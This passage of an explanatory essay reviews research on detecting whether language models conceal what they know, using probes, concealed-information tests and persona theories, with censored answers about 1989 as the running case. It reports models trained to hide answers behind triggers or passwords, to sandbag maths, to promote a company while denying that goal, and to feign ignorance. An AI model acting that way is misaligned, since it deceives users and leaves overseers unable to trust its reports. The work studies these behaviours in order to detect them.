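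If such a probe rates the sentence about the soldiers as true while the model denies the shooting in conversation, the model may be withholding what it knows. But the probe may respond to something other than truth, which would make this evidence weaker. One recent test was designed to settle this with a method that police use on suspects who deny knowing about a crime.

### The Concealed Information Test

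*Testing a potential alternative to traditional identification procedures* explains the Concealed Information Test with the example of a suspect who denies knowing anything about the theft of a blue Porsche. An examiner asks whether the stolen car was a white Bentley, a green Mercedes, a blue Porsche, a yellow Ferrari or a black Jaguar, and measures a bodily reaction to each, such as a change in how well the skin conducts electricity. Someone who knows nothing about the theft has no reason to react more to one car than to another, but the thief tends to react most strongly to the Porsche. The examiner repeats this with other details of the crime. Examiners in Japan give about 5,000 of these tests a year, according to *Eye see through you! Eye tracking unmasks concealed face recognition despite countermeasures*.

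The psychologist David Lykken made the concealed information test known in 1959 with an experiment in which some participants committed a mock crime. Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, reports that the test identified 88% of the participants who had committed the crime and misidentified none of the others. In later studies, a randomly chosen person who recognised the details had an 82% to 94% chance of reacting more strongly than a randomly chosen person who did not, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers often use this probability, called the area under the curve (AUC), to score probes as well.

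American police prefer a different test, in which the examiner asks directly whether the suspect did it. According to Ben-Shakhar, the main problem with this test is that no bodily reaction is specific to lying, and an accusation can upset an innocent person too. Testing for recognition makes the risk of a false accusation easy to calculate. Someone who has not heard the details has a one in five chance of reacting most strongly to the right item on any one question. This would happen on six questions in a row only about once in 15,600 tests.

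The test does less well in real investigations. In two studies of Israeli police cases, it wrongly implicated only 2% and 5% of innocent suspects but missed 42% and 20% of guilty ones, perhaps because the examiners asked each suspect only two or so questions. Recognizing a detail also doesn't prove guilt, since an innocent suspect may have read about the Porsche in a newspaper. Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues point out in *It's a match!?* (2019) that the test does not establish where a memory came from.

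### Finding the answer a model recognises

In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Hiskias Dingeto applies the same method to activations. The tester asks the model a multiple-choice question and compares its activations for the right option with those for the wrong ones (the distractors). The distractors have to be plausible, as in the stolen-car example. For the running case, a tester could use the statements about 1989 from *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, whose distractors include the claim that the soldiers came to bring humanitarian aid.

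The tester starts with other questions, ones that the model answers correctly when nothing pushes it to conceal. For each question, the tester records the activations at the last token of every option, at one chosen layer, and subtracts the average for the distractors from the activations for the right option. Averaging these differences over all the questions gives a list of numbers, w:

w = average over questions of (x for the right option − average x for the distractors)

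The subtraction cancels whatever the options have in common, such as the subject and the wording of the question, and leaves a direction in which right answers tend to differ from wrong ones. Ten questions were enough to find a usable direction in Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model.

For a new question, the tester gives each option j the projection score rⱼ = xⱼ · w, which measures how far its activations lie along that direction. Dingeto treats the option with the highest score as the one the model recognises as correct. A concealment score, D, then compares it with the option the model actually gave:

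D = (highest score) − (score of the option given)

Suppose the four options score 1.8, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, and the model gives the second. Then D = 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5. One option stands out and the model has chosen another, as it would if it were concealing the answer. If the scores are instead 0.3, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.1, and the model again gives the second option, D is only 0.1. No option stands out, as we would expect if the model were guessing. D is also small when the model gives the option it recognises, because that option has the highest score.

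A model that replies "I have no information" has chosen no option, so D cannot be computed. For open questions, Dingeto collects several answers from the model, with and without pressure to conceal, treats them as the options, and uses only the highest score. On trivia questions, this method distinguished between answers a model was hiding and answers it did not know, with an AUC of 0.78.

D also requires a version of the model from before it learned to conceal, because the tester works out the direction from that version's honest answers. Outsiders seldom have one for a Chinese model. DeepSeek-R1-70B is an exception, because anyone can download the Llama model that DeepSeek started from. The evidence comes from models that Dingeto or other researchers had instructed or trained to hide answers to exam and trivia questions. Dingeto did not test political censorship.

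### What survives concealment

The table shows how often the highest-scoring option was correct. The last column gives this rate for questions the model did not know, which Dingeto calls the unknown-item baseline. Guessing among four options would be correct 25% of the time.

| Condition | Answers the model had known | Unknown-item baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Told to answer wrongly (eight models) | 70 to 87% | 28 to 40% |
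| Trained to answer wrongly unless a trigger appears | 85% | 30% |
| Trained to answer properly only after a password | 93% | about 30% |
| Trained to break down on hazardous subjects | 90% | about 30% |
| After unlearning with RMU (Gemma 2 9B) | 39% | 35% |
| After unlearning with RMU (Qwen2.5-7B, biology) | 36% | 35% |

So the signal survived every kind of concealment in the table and almost vanished after unlearning. The difference was not always so clear. When Dingeto removed only cybersecurity knowledge from a model, recognition also fell from 91% to 68% in biology and from 76% to 51% in chemistry. In another model, zephyr-7b-beta, a different unlearning method reduced recognition only from 91% to 51%.

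A fall to the baseline suggests that the model can't use the facts in its current state, but it doesn't show that they are gone from its parameters. Light retraining might still bring them back. RMU also works by disrupting activations, so it may scramble what the test measures.

The signal Dingeto found also varied by layer. When Gemma 2 9B was concealing an answer, recognition was at the baseline in the early layers, rose to 85% at layer 24 of 43, and fell back towards the baseline near the output. The fall may have nothing to do with concealment, because late layers mostly prepare the next token in any model. The pattern therefore doesn't establish that the middle layers identify the right answer and the later ones replace it with the false answer.

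A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether models use the recognition direction, Dingeto added it to the activations for a wrong option and measured how often the model then chose that option. Gemma 2 9B did so 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Pushing the activations towards the option's letter, such as A or B, had no effect, so the recognition direction was not simply making the model output a letter. Microsoft's phi-4 chose the wrong option 12% of the time when the recognition direction was added. These results partly meet Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use, because the models draw on the direction to some extent. But most of their choices didn't change, and Dingeto could not show that the models need the direction to answer correctly.

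A probe might also infer the right answer from the wrong one. If a model always lies about questions with two options, the right answer is whichever option it did not give, so a probe could detect the option the model is about to output, reverse it, and score almost perfectly without detecting any belief. One such probe was right 98.5% of the time. When Dingeto trained it only on questions that the model had answered honestly and tested it on questions where the model was lying, its accuracy fell to chance. The four-option test passed the same check. Reversing the model's answer is also much less useful with four options, because ruling out the wrong option it will give still leaves three candidates.

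Reading activations seems most useful when a model confidently conceals what it knows. For Gemma 2 9B, Dingeto compared the internal test with a detector that used only the probabilities of the model's possible answers. As the model grew more confident in its false answers, the detector's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the internal test's stayed near 0.95. Fluent official accounts of 1989 are also confident false answers, but the comparison covered only one model and no political questions.

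### Known and invented subjects

Dingeto's test needs a list of possible answers. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether a model knows anything about a subject without giving it any answers. They paired each question with a copy that had the identifying names changed. For example, the copy of "Which school does Harry Potter attend?" might ask about a Henry Porter. They then subtracted the activations for the copy from those for the original. This should remove most of the effect of grammar and wording and leave what the name Harry Potter contributes.

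The differences should point in similar directions across questions if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't. To measure the scatter, the researchers sorted the questions on a subject into ten batches, averaged the differences within each batch, and compared the directions of the ten averages. Their most sensitive measure is 1 minus the average squared cosine of the angle between each pair of directions. It equals 0 when all the directions coincide and 1 when they are all at right angles to each other.

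The study used 96 questions about the Harry Potter novels and 100 about authors whom other researchers had invented for a benchmark, so that no model could have read about them. In all ten models tested, the differences were more scattered for the invented authors, by 0.69 on average. The choice of questions may explain some of this gap, because the Harry Potter questions share one fictional world while the benchmark covers many unrelated authors. The measure may also detect familiarity with a name rather than knowledge of particular facts. A model that had learned about Tiananmen Square only from guidebooks could produce a tight cluster without knowing about the shooting.

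Peleg and colleagues also applied their measures to unlearned models. After gradient ascent, Llama 3 8B's answers had nothing in common with the correct ones, yet the cluster was almost as tight as before. This is good evidence that the training mainly changed what the model said. RMU loosened the clusters more but did not eliminate them. In Dingeto's tests, however, RMU reduced recognition to about the baseline. The two results are compatible, since a model could still treat Harry Potter as a familiar subject after losing the ability to pick out the right answers about him.

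The measures predict less reliably whether someone could recover the facts. The more scattered the differences were after unlearning, the less the model recovered when its prompt contained worked examples (a correlation of −0.51). For two other recovery methods, related measures of scatter correlated with recovery about as strongly, but in the opposite direction.

### Probes on politically censored answers

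Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes directly on censored subjects. They trained the probes on 163,016 conversations, most of them artificial, in which the text itself shows whether the assistant's final statement is false. For example, the assistant might give a wrong answer and then claim it was accurate. They wanted to know whether the probes would also detect falsehoods that a reader could identify only by knowing what the model believes.

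The researchers put Casademunt and colleagues' 90 questions on subjects that China censors to five Qwen3.5 models of different sizes and to Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI. Claude Haiku 4.5, an American model, rated from 0 to 100 its confidence that each answer contained a falsehood. The researchers counted answers rated above 90 as deceptive and those below 10 as honest, and left out refusals and answers with scores in between.

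After each answer, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and ran the probe twice, once with "Yes" filled in as the model's reply and once with "No". Their result was the difference between the two scores. Like Dingeto's subtraction of the distractors, this removes some of the effect of the answer's subject and style.

All four types of probe reached an AUC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, where they reached 0.61 to 0.80. Flagging answers also requires a threshold. With a threshold set on the training material, two of the probe types flagged 86% to 100% of the deceptive answers from the four larger Qwen models and at most 4% of the honest ones. On Kimi K3, the two types that read many tokens at once flagged all the deceptive answers, while the two simpler types flagged 17% and 43%.

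These scores are for the easiest cases. Between 81% and 92% of each model's answers fell in the middle range and were never used. The honest answers for each model came from 2 to 22 questions, so a probe could have raised its score by detecting which subjects tend to get honest answers. Comparing true and false answers to the same question would rule this out.

The judge also assessed whether an answer was false, not whether the model believed it. But if Qwen had believed the official account, a probe trained on unrelated falsehoods would probably not have flagged it. The result is therefore evidence that the models did not believe at least their most blatant falsehoods, unless the probe was responding to the stilted tone of an official statement.

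Hollinsworth and colleagues also found this out without probes. They asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and measured how likely it was to answer "No" rather than "Yes". This measure alone gave an AUC between 0.70 and 0.96 on the Qwen models and 1.00 on Kimi K3. The probability of a "No" can be quite informative even when a model would usually claim to have been truthful.

### What a probe may be tracking instead of belief

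The worry that a probe may detect something that merely coincides with truth goes back to *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), an early attempt to find a model's knowledge without labelled examples. Its method gives the network each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". It then looks for a property of the activations that assigns the two versions probabilities adding up to about 1, with neither close to one half. Truth should fit this pattern because one answer is right and the other is wrong.

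Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that properties other than truth can also hold for either a claim or its denial but not both. Their experiments showed that unsupervised methods find whichever property is most prominent. One such property could be whether Chinese state media would print a given statement about June 1989. A probe could detect that property instead of truth, and a tester would then mistake the official account for the model's belief.

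Dingeto's main reply is that the test compares options within one question, so a property they all share cannot identify the right one. Dingeto also found that, for one model trained to conceal, the right option could be identified 30% of the time from its text alone and 82% of the time from the model's activations. On open trivia questions the gap was much smaller (68% from text, 74% from activations), probably because the right answer is also the one most relevant to the question. The reply is therefore good for multiple choice but rather weak for open questions, which are closer to what users ask about 1989.

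Even so, the probe might be tracking what most people believe. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) acknowledges that a model's beliefs are hard to separate from commonly held ones. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested a related possibility by predicting whether a model's answers were correct, using either its own activations or another model's. On a random sample of questions, the model's own activations gave no real advantage over those of a strong outside model. Where the models disagreed, the model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematical ones. Most of what such probes detect may therefore be common to many models, although there is some evidence of knowledge particular to each one.

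Probes that tracked only common opinion should classify a false belief planted in a single model as false. Slocum and colleagues' probes usually classified such beliefs as true, but they did the same for claims that a system prompt had merely told the model to treat as true, so they may be detecting whatever the conversation takes for granted. When the researchers warned the models that they had been trained on false facts and should examine their beliefs, the probe scores for the false claims fell further in models prompted with the claims than in models trained on them. A tester might use a similar warning to find out whether a model's false account comes from instructions or has replaced its belief.

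Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is recalling something from training, not whether what it says is true. When a model produces a falsehood from a strong learned association, its activations look much as they do when it states a fact. A model trained on thousands of copies of the official account of 1989 could recall that account as readily as the shooting. Dingeto's results don't rule this out for political subjects, because the exam questions had no well-publicised false answer competing with the true one.

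### A mismatch without concealment

Even if the probe detects what the model takes to be true, the model may give a different answer for reasons unrelated to hiding it. The best evidence comes from *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), which studied ordinary factual questions whose answers no developer had reason to suppress.

They define knowledge as a matter of degree. Take every pair made up of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question, and give each answer a score. The model's knowledge, K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

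K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

K depends on how one scores the answers. An external score uses only the model's token probabilities, such as the probability of writing the answer, or of responding "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score can also use activations, usually through a probe. A model has hidden knowledge if its average K over many questions is clearly higher with an internal score than with any external score.

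One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table gives three of the scores for Gemma 2 9B. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it true | Probe score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
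| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model would usually write "BMW", but the probe ranks both correct answers above all the incorrect ones. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, K averaged 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

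Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) suggests that what looks like hidden knowledge may be context-dependent recall, in which a model retrieves a fact when the question resembles the training text but not otherwise. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) lists other causes of disagreement between probes and answers, including models that make things up and differences in how well the two are calibrated. So a model that has hidden knowledge in Gekhman and colleagues' sense is not always withholding it.

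Failed recall is a poor explanation for most denials of the 1989 shooting, because a great many texts describe it and models that deny it often give detailed accounts once a tester changes the context. Failed recall is more plausible for details that few texts discuss, such as the maker of an old bus or the name of a dissident's lawyer. For these, a tester could compare how much a model's answers change with context on censored facts and on equally obscure uncensored ones. If the answers change much more on the censored facts, ordinary forgetfulness can't account for the difference.

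Researchers can also test recall without reading activations. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies the first token of the right answer and checks whether the model can finish it. For comparison, it supplies first tokens of wrong answers of the same type that were equally likely beforehand. Success would show that the answer was accessible to the model, but not whether suppression or poor recall had kept the model from giving it.

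### How anyone could check a probe

A probe depends on the examples used to train and test it. Researchers must decide which answers the model knows or believes, and their evidence is nearly always something it has said. Dingeto counts an answer as known if the model gives it when nothing pushes it to conceal. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what the helpful assistant consistently says without an incentive to lie, and checks for consistency with five replies to each question. The probe therefore can't independently confirm that a model's answers to neutral questions reveal its beliefs, because the researchers assumed this when they chose the examples.

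*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes a circularity in testing lie detectors. Proving that a model is lying requires showing that it believes otherwise, which is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies they can expose in some other way, so the tests leave out the best-hidden beliefs, which would matter most.

To solve this, they trained 13 models whose written reasoning revealed what they believed. One had learned to assume that the user was a woman. When a user asked it to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine forms. When asked directly whether it believed the user was male or female, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it knew, but replied, "I don't have any information about your gender". The experiments provide no clearer case of feigned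 ignorance. Cywiński and colleagues' earlier gender models applied the assumption to new tasks much less reliably, so it is less certain that they held any such belief.

The detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested typically had a balanced accuracy of 81% to 85% on models that had only been told to lie. On the 13 trained models, the detectors that used activations or token probabilities scored only 50% to 65%, where guessing would score 50%. A judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 82%, partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that appeared in that reasoning.

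Hollinsworth and colleagues later got better results on seven of these models with their larger training set. Their probe had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.83 on the two models that concealed the user's gender. At a threshold that flagged at most 2% of honest denials, it caught 48% of the false denials from the model that assumed the user was a woman and 25% from the one that assumed the user was a man. Asking the models was more informative than the probe for these claims of ignorance, since their probability of admitting that they had been untruthful caught 74% and 61% of the false denials.

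A low score on any of these tests is harder to interpret than a high one. A developer can train a model to defeat a probe while keeping the knowledge, so if the developer may have done this, a low score doesn't establish that the model lacks the knowledge. Without an earlier version of the model for comparison, Dingeto's test also can't distinguish knowledge that was removed from knowledge the model never had. This is less serious here, because a claim of ignorance would be true in either case.

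## Whether the network, the assistant character or the service is the one that knows

A probe measures what one network computes during one conversation, but the user reads the assistant character's words, which other software may have changed. Anyone who says that a model knows about the shooting in Beijing but denies it assumes that the same thing does both. It could be the trained network, the assistant character, the single conversation or the whole service. If one of these has the information and another makes the denial, perhaps none of them is feigning ignorance.

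### What each candidate knows and denies

The information is in the trained network. If the network's parameters encode accounts of the shooting that can still affect what it writes, it meets the less demanding standards for knowledge, such as those for tacit knowledge. It is harder to say that the network denies anything, because it continues whatever text it receives. The same parameters can produce a denial, an accurate account, or a speech by a general who defends the shooting. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the view that we talk to the network, partly because its behaviour varies too much between contexts to fit one set of beliefs. The hardware is also a poor candidate, since a server can handle many conversations at once and one conversation can pass through several servers.

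A single conversation is usually more coherent. Beckmann and Butlin defend a conversation as a candidate because so much information passes from one token to the next. At each layer, the network stores information about every token it has processed and uses it to process later ones. At the 101st token, Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of the stored information works like an intention. When Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began. On this view, the ten conversations about 3 June 1989 contain ten separate subjects.

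A service can deny something that its network has just stated. DeepSeek's network wrote a correct summary about feminist posts, and a filter then replaced it on the screen. If the replacement had been "I have no information about that", the service would have claimed ignorance, although no part of it both had the information and denied having it. A company can do the same if an engineer knows about a fault and a press officer, whom nobody has told, announces that the company knows of none. The press officer is sincere, but the company has still misled the public.

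Some services also switch networks partway through a conversation. The new network can't use the old one's stored activations, so it reads the transcript from the beginning and computes its own. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds, one after the other. A service could therefore replace a network that answers frankly about the shooting with one that never learned about it, while the user still sees one assistant.

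| Candidate | Does it know about the shooting? | Does it deny it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained network | Yes, by the weaker standards, if its parameters hold the facts in usable form | Only in the sense that it makes a denial probable |
| Assistant character | Only if the network portrays a character who knows | Yes, the denial is the character's own statement |
| Single conversation | Perhaps, if the facts can affect what happens in it | Yes, in eight of the ten conversations |
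| Whole service | Yes, if any part of it can supply the facts | Yes, even if a filter wrote the denial |

### The persona selection model

The assistant character is the hardest of the four to assess, because its beliefs may differ from what the network has learned. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare the network to an author. To predict text by and about people, the network has to learn how people with different beliefs, goals and tempers behave, so after pretraining it can portray many characters. Post-training then selects and refines one, which they call the Assistant. An author can know who committed the murder while the detective in the novel does not, and the network could likewise have information that the Assistant lacks.

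Part of the evidence comes from how training generalises. Training a network to slip security flaws into code also leads it to express a wish to harm people, unless the training examples explicitly request insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that the network learns what sort of character would behave as the examples do, and someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious. They predict that training a model to say it doesn't know something it does know will produce a character more willing to lie, so they prefer training it to say that it can't discuss the matter. The results of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fit this prediction, since models that stated falsehoods that contradicted beliefs they still held also behaved worse elsewhere.

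A model could learn to deny knowing about an event without playing a character who lies. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developer trains it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to play an Alice who knows the results and pretends not to. Or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, who really doesn't know the results, whenever the Olympics come up.

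A tester could try to tell these apart by continuing the conversation after the denial. Alice could still discuss the American election of 2024, but Bob couldn't. Similarly, a tester could ask a model that has just denied the shooting about Mikhail Gorbachev's visit to Beijing three weeks earlier. If it also shows no knowledge of the visit, but describes it well in other conversations, it may have switched to a less informed character. The test is limited because a network could also learn to play someone ignorant of just one event.

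Something has to trigger the switch to Bob. Marks and colleagues suggest that a simple mechanism, which they call a router, could do this by detecting the subject of the question. Detecting the word "Olympics" doesn't require knowing who won. They contrast this with two more extreme views. On the operating system view, the network only runs the simulation, and all goals belong to the characters in it. On the masked shoggoth view, named after a monster in horror fiction, the network is an agent that plays the Assistant for purposes of its own. If that were right, the network could be feigning ignorance, whatever the Assistant believed.

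The Assistant's traits also appear in text that the Assistant doesn't write, which is a difficulty for the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promised to toss a coin, then pose a problem about dice if it landed heads or ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. When the model completed the user's report of the toss, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas the network before post-training usually gave the two about equal chances. Similarly, Casademunt and colleagues' Qwen models sometimes stayed censored when they wrote the user's side of the conversation. Marks and colleagues say that the network may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, or that these may leak into everything it writes. They don't think the evidence settles how much of a model's behaviour its persona explains.

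Another objection is that knowing oneself involves more than settling on a character. *A new paper and microsite about self-models and identity in AIs*, a forum post, points out that people have evidence about their own past behaviour and can reflect on it. A model with similar abilities could answer a question about its knowledge by trying to recall the event instead of working out what a typical assistant would say.

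But if the network is like an author, it can also invent a secret. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. They find it extremely implausible that training gave the model that goal. R1 may also have invented the list of forbidden subjects it wrote after Rager and Bau started its reasoning for it. A character's confession is poor evidence about the network unless it includes details that the network could not have made up.

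### Minds in characters and in regions of persona space

Keeling and Street (2026) go further in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, arguing that a character can plausibly have a mind even if the network has none. They are interpretationists, so they test for a mind by asking whether attributing beliefs is the best way to predict behaviour. They compare the character to a ruthless queen played by someone called Roberta in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. The other player can predict the queen's next move by asking what the queen wants, but asking what Roberta wants works at least as well and still works when Roberta breaks character, so the queen has no mind besides Roberta's.

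Keeling and Street argue that there is nothing like a person behind the assistant. Several copies of a network, or several different networks, may generate its replies, and a network doesn't behave much like a person outside the chat format. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats with no chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file. Keeling and Street infer that the mind, if there is one, belongs to the character and exists in the exchange between the user and the network.

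The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the character that seems to last through a conversation is an illusion. Ten replies may come from ten data centres, with only the transcript to connect them. Keeling and Street reply that different networks can sustain one character if they are similar enough, just as a series of men take on the role of the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*. They concede that some characters are too simple to need explaining in terms of a mind. If a user tells a model to be a pirate, for example, we can predict most of its replies from the instruction alone.

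On their view, a character that concealed its knowledge perfectly would count as ignorant, unless one also considers what it would have said in other circumstances. If it denies the shooting throughout a conversation and never slips, the simplest way to predict its replies is to assume that it doesn't know. The view works better when other behaviour reveals the belief. Cooney and colleagues' gender model claimed to have no information about the user's gender but used feminine forms when translating into French. The best way to predict both replies is to assume that the character believes the user is a woman and is hiding that belief.

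Beckmann and Butlin look for characters inside the network instead. They draw on work by Lu and colleagues, who had three open models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and averaged each model's activations in each role. In Google's Gemma 2 27B, only 4 directions out of more than 4,000 accounted for 70% of the variation between roles, compared with 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The direction that accounted for the most variation ran from roles that resemble the default assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as ghost and nomad.

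Beckmann and Butlin suggest that this space contains a few stable regions that models tend to enter and stay in. One belongs to the helpful assistant, and another to the malicious character that appears after training on insecure code. A third may belong to a character that claims to be conscious. In a small experiment, they gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation that had drifted into this third character, then edited the stored activations from its earlier replies to move them back towards the assistant. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten replies before the edit and a language model in all ten after it.

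Beckmann and Butlin propose two ways of counting minds by region. Each stretch of conversation within one region could be a separate mind, or one mind could include every such stretch in every conversation with the same network. If all ten replies about 1989 came from the assistant region, the second way of counting makes the assistant one mind that has the information and usually doesn't give it. But the assistant carries no memories or intentions from one conversation to another, so nothing connects the ten. Beckmann and Butlin accept that this is a significant disadvantage. The view also depends on the regions having real boundaries, and the evidence for them is still partial.

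Researchers also disagree about how much changes when a network changes character. Beckmann and Butlin cite one study in which an internal signal of truth depended on the persona, and another in which such signals stayed largely intact when the network played historical figures such as Charles Darwin. They suggest that an ordinary role is a shallow layer on top of a deeper persona. If an assistant that has never heard of the shooting is only a role, a probe that reads the truth signal should still detect the network's information about the shooting, even though the assistant denies it. If the assistant is a deeper persona, the probe might rate the denial as true, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the network no longer had the information.

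### One denial for two kinds of customer

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model for which the same denial should be a lie in one setting and true in another. The last line of its system prompt identified the user as an enterprise or free customer. The model was supposed to steer enterprise customers who asked about graphics chips towards renting them from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and to deny having this goal. With free customers, it was supposed to behave like the original model, Qwen3.6-27B.

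To put the goal into the parameters, the researchers gave written instructions to a copy of the original model, telling it to promote Bird Labs to enterprise customers. They then trained the new model, which did not see the instructions, to match the copy's token probabilities. In tests about graphics chips, the new model recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 replies to enterprise customers and in no replies to free customers. It denied having the goal in every interrogation under both settings.

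The researchers removed the model's written reasoning and ran a probe on its denials, comparing them with honest denials of goals it didn't have. At a threshold that flagged at most 2% of honest denials, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free customers. The AUC was 0.997 in the enterprise setting and 0.745 in the free one. Hollinsworth and colleagues explain this difference in terms of personas, saying we might describe the one that free customers meet as a persona that "believes" it has no hidden goal.

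A simpler explanation is that the denial to free customers is true and the network represents it as true. A salesperson who earns commission only on sales to businesses can honestly tell a private customer that they have no reason to push a particular brand. If "you" in the question means the assistant in this conversation, that assistant has no hidden goal, and we don't need to posit a second believer with a different view of the facts. A tester could separate the two explanations by asking the assistant, in the free setting, what it recommends to enterprise customers. A persona that knows nothing about Bird Labs couldn't answer, whereas an assistant that knows its goal applies only to enterprise customers could either answer or lie.

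Alternatively, the network may have the information in both settings but use it in only one, in which case a probe could miss it in the other. The researchers had also trained the model to reveal its goal to enterprise customers who gave a password, and it did so in 99 of 100 attempts. In the free setting it revealed the goal once in 100 attempts, reciting the instructions about Bird Labs. One case is not much evidence, but the model is unlikely to have guessed those instructions, so the information was probably still at least partly available in the free setting.

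This explanation is also possible, because the probe's AUC was 0.745, and a probe that detected no difference would score 0.5. But the comparison denials were about other goals, so the probe may have been responding partly to the subject of the question.

The experiment doesn't transfer neatly to censorship. An assistant can have a goal with one user and not with another, but the fact that soldiers shot protesters in 1989 doesn't depend on the user. If a network had one persona for Chinese speakers that believed nothing happened, and another for English speakers that knew about the shooting, the first would be mistaken rather than pretending. Mistral Medium, which denied the Xinjiang camps in Chinese but never in French or English, would be a good model for testing this. If a probe flagged the Chinese denials as false, that would be evidence against a separate Chinese persona that sincerely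 believes them.

### A model that may not know its own habit

Another model that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, math-sandbagger, answers maths questions wrongly in English and correctly in Spanish, and denies doing worse than it could. The probe was poor at separating these denials from honest ones: it caught 5% of them at the same kind of threshold, and its AUC was only 0.63. When the researchers put a maths question and the model's own wrong answer into the conversation before asking about its behaviour, the AUC rose to 0.93.

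They take this as evidence that the model doesn't necessarily believe it has the habit until it sees an example. Similarly, a person who interrupts constantly may sincerely deny it until they hear a recording. A second method, which used another model to interpret the activations, also did worst on math-sandbagger, although its AUC of 0.80 was higher than the probe's.

But the researchers counted a denial as a lie only if the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden behaviour. In one example, the model wrote that it was "indeed trained to underperform on math questions in English", which makes it hard to call the model ignorant of that training. The researchers removed this reasoning before they ran the probe, so the model may have formed the belief while reasoning and not formed it again when it processed the shortened transcript. They also suggest that the wording may have affected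 the probe's result, because "I am trained to do this" is a slightly different belief from "I do this".

The example may also have created the belief that the probe then detected. A wrong answer in the conversation is evidence that the model answers wrongly, and the probe was trained mostly on statements that contradicted something earlier in the conversation. Adding an example raised the AUC for all eight models, including those whose denials the probe already detected well. The rise to 0.93 therefore shows that the probe can work on this model, but it doesn't show what the model believed before it saw the example.

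This matters for the running case because "I have no information about that" is also a statement about oneself. A network could have the facts about 1989 and still represent itself as lacking them, like Radford's examinee, who knew the date but thought he was guessing. Its claim of ignorance would be false but sincere. If a probe rated the claim as honest, the rating would reflect what the model believed about itself, and a tester would still have to check separately whether it had the facts.

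### Characters who know too much

A network playing someone who knows less than it does has to keep the extra information out of that character's lines. In October 2026, *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested how well models do this. In one scene, two mechanics talk in Spanish about where a mirror is hidden, within earshot of a character who speaks no Spanish. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics said. The network can translate the Spanish, but the character should not know what it means.

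Each of the 480 scenes had a twin that differed only in the hidden object and place. Zhang took the percentage of replies that mentioned the scene's own hidden fact and subtracted the percentage that mentioned the twin's. The result would be about 0 if the characters were guessing and 100 if they always revealed the hidden fact. Across 11 open models, it was 67 for speech the character couldn't understand and 72 for speech the character couldn't hear. Most of the models answered correctly when asked, out of character, what the character could perceive. Some characters said they hadn't understood any of the speech and then repeated part of it.

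The leaks also affected what characters did. When four of the models had to choose where a character would search, changing a fact that the character couldn't know shifted the choice by 49 to 63 percentage points. The leaks were nearly as large when Zhang asked the models to write the line as the scene's author, which suggests that these networks write from everything they have read and don't keep a separate record of what the character knows.

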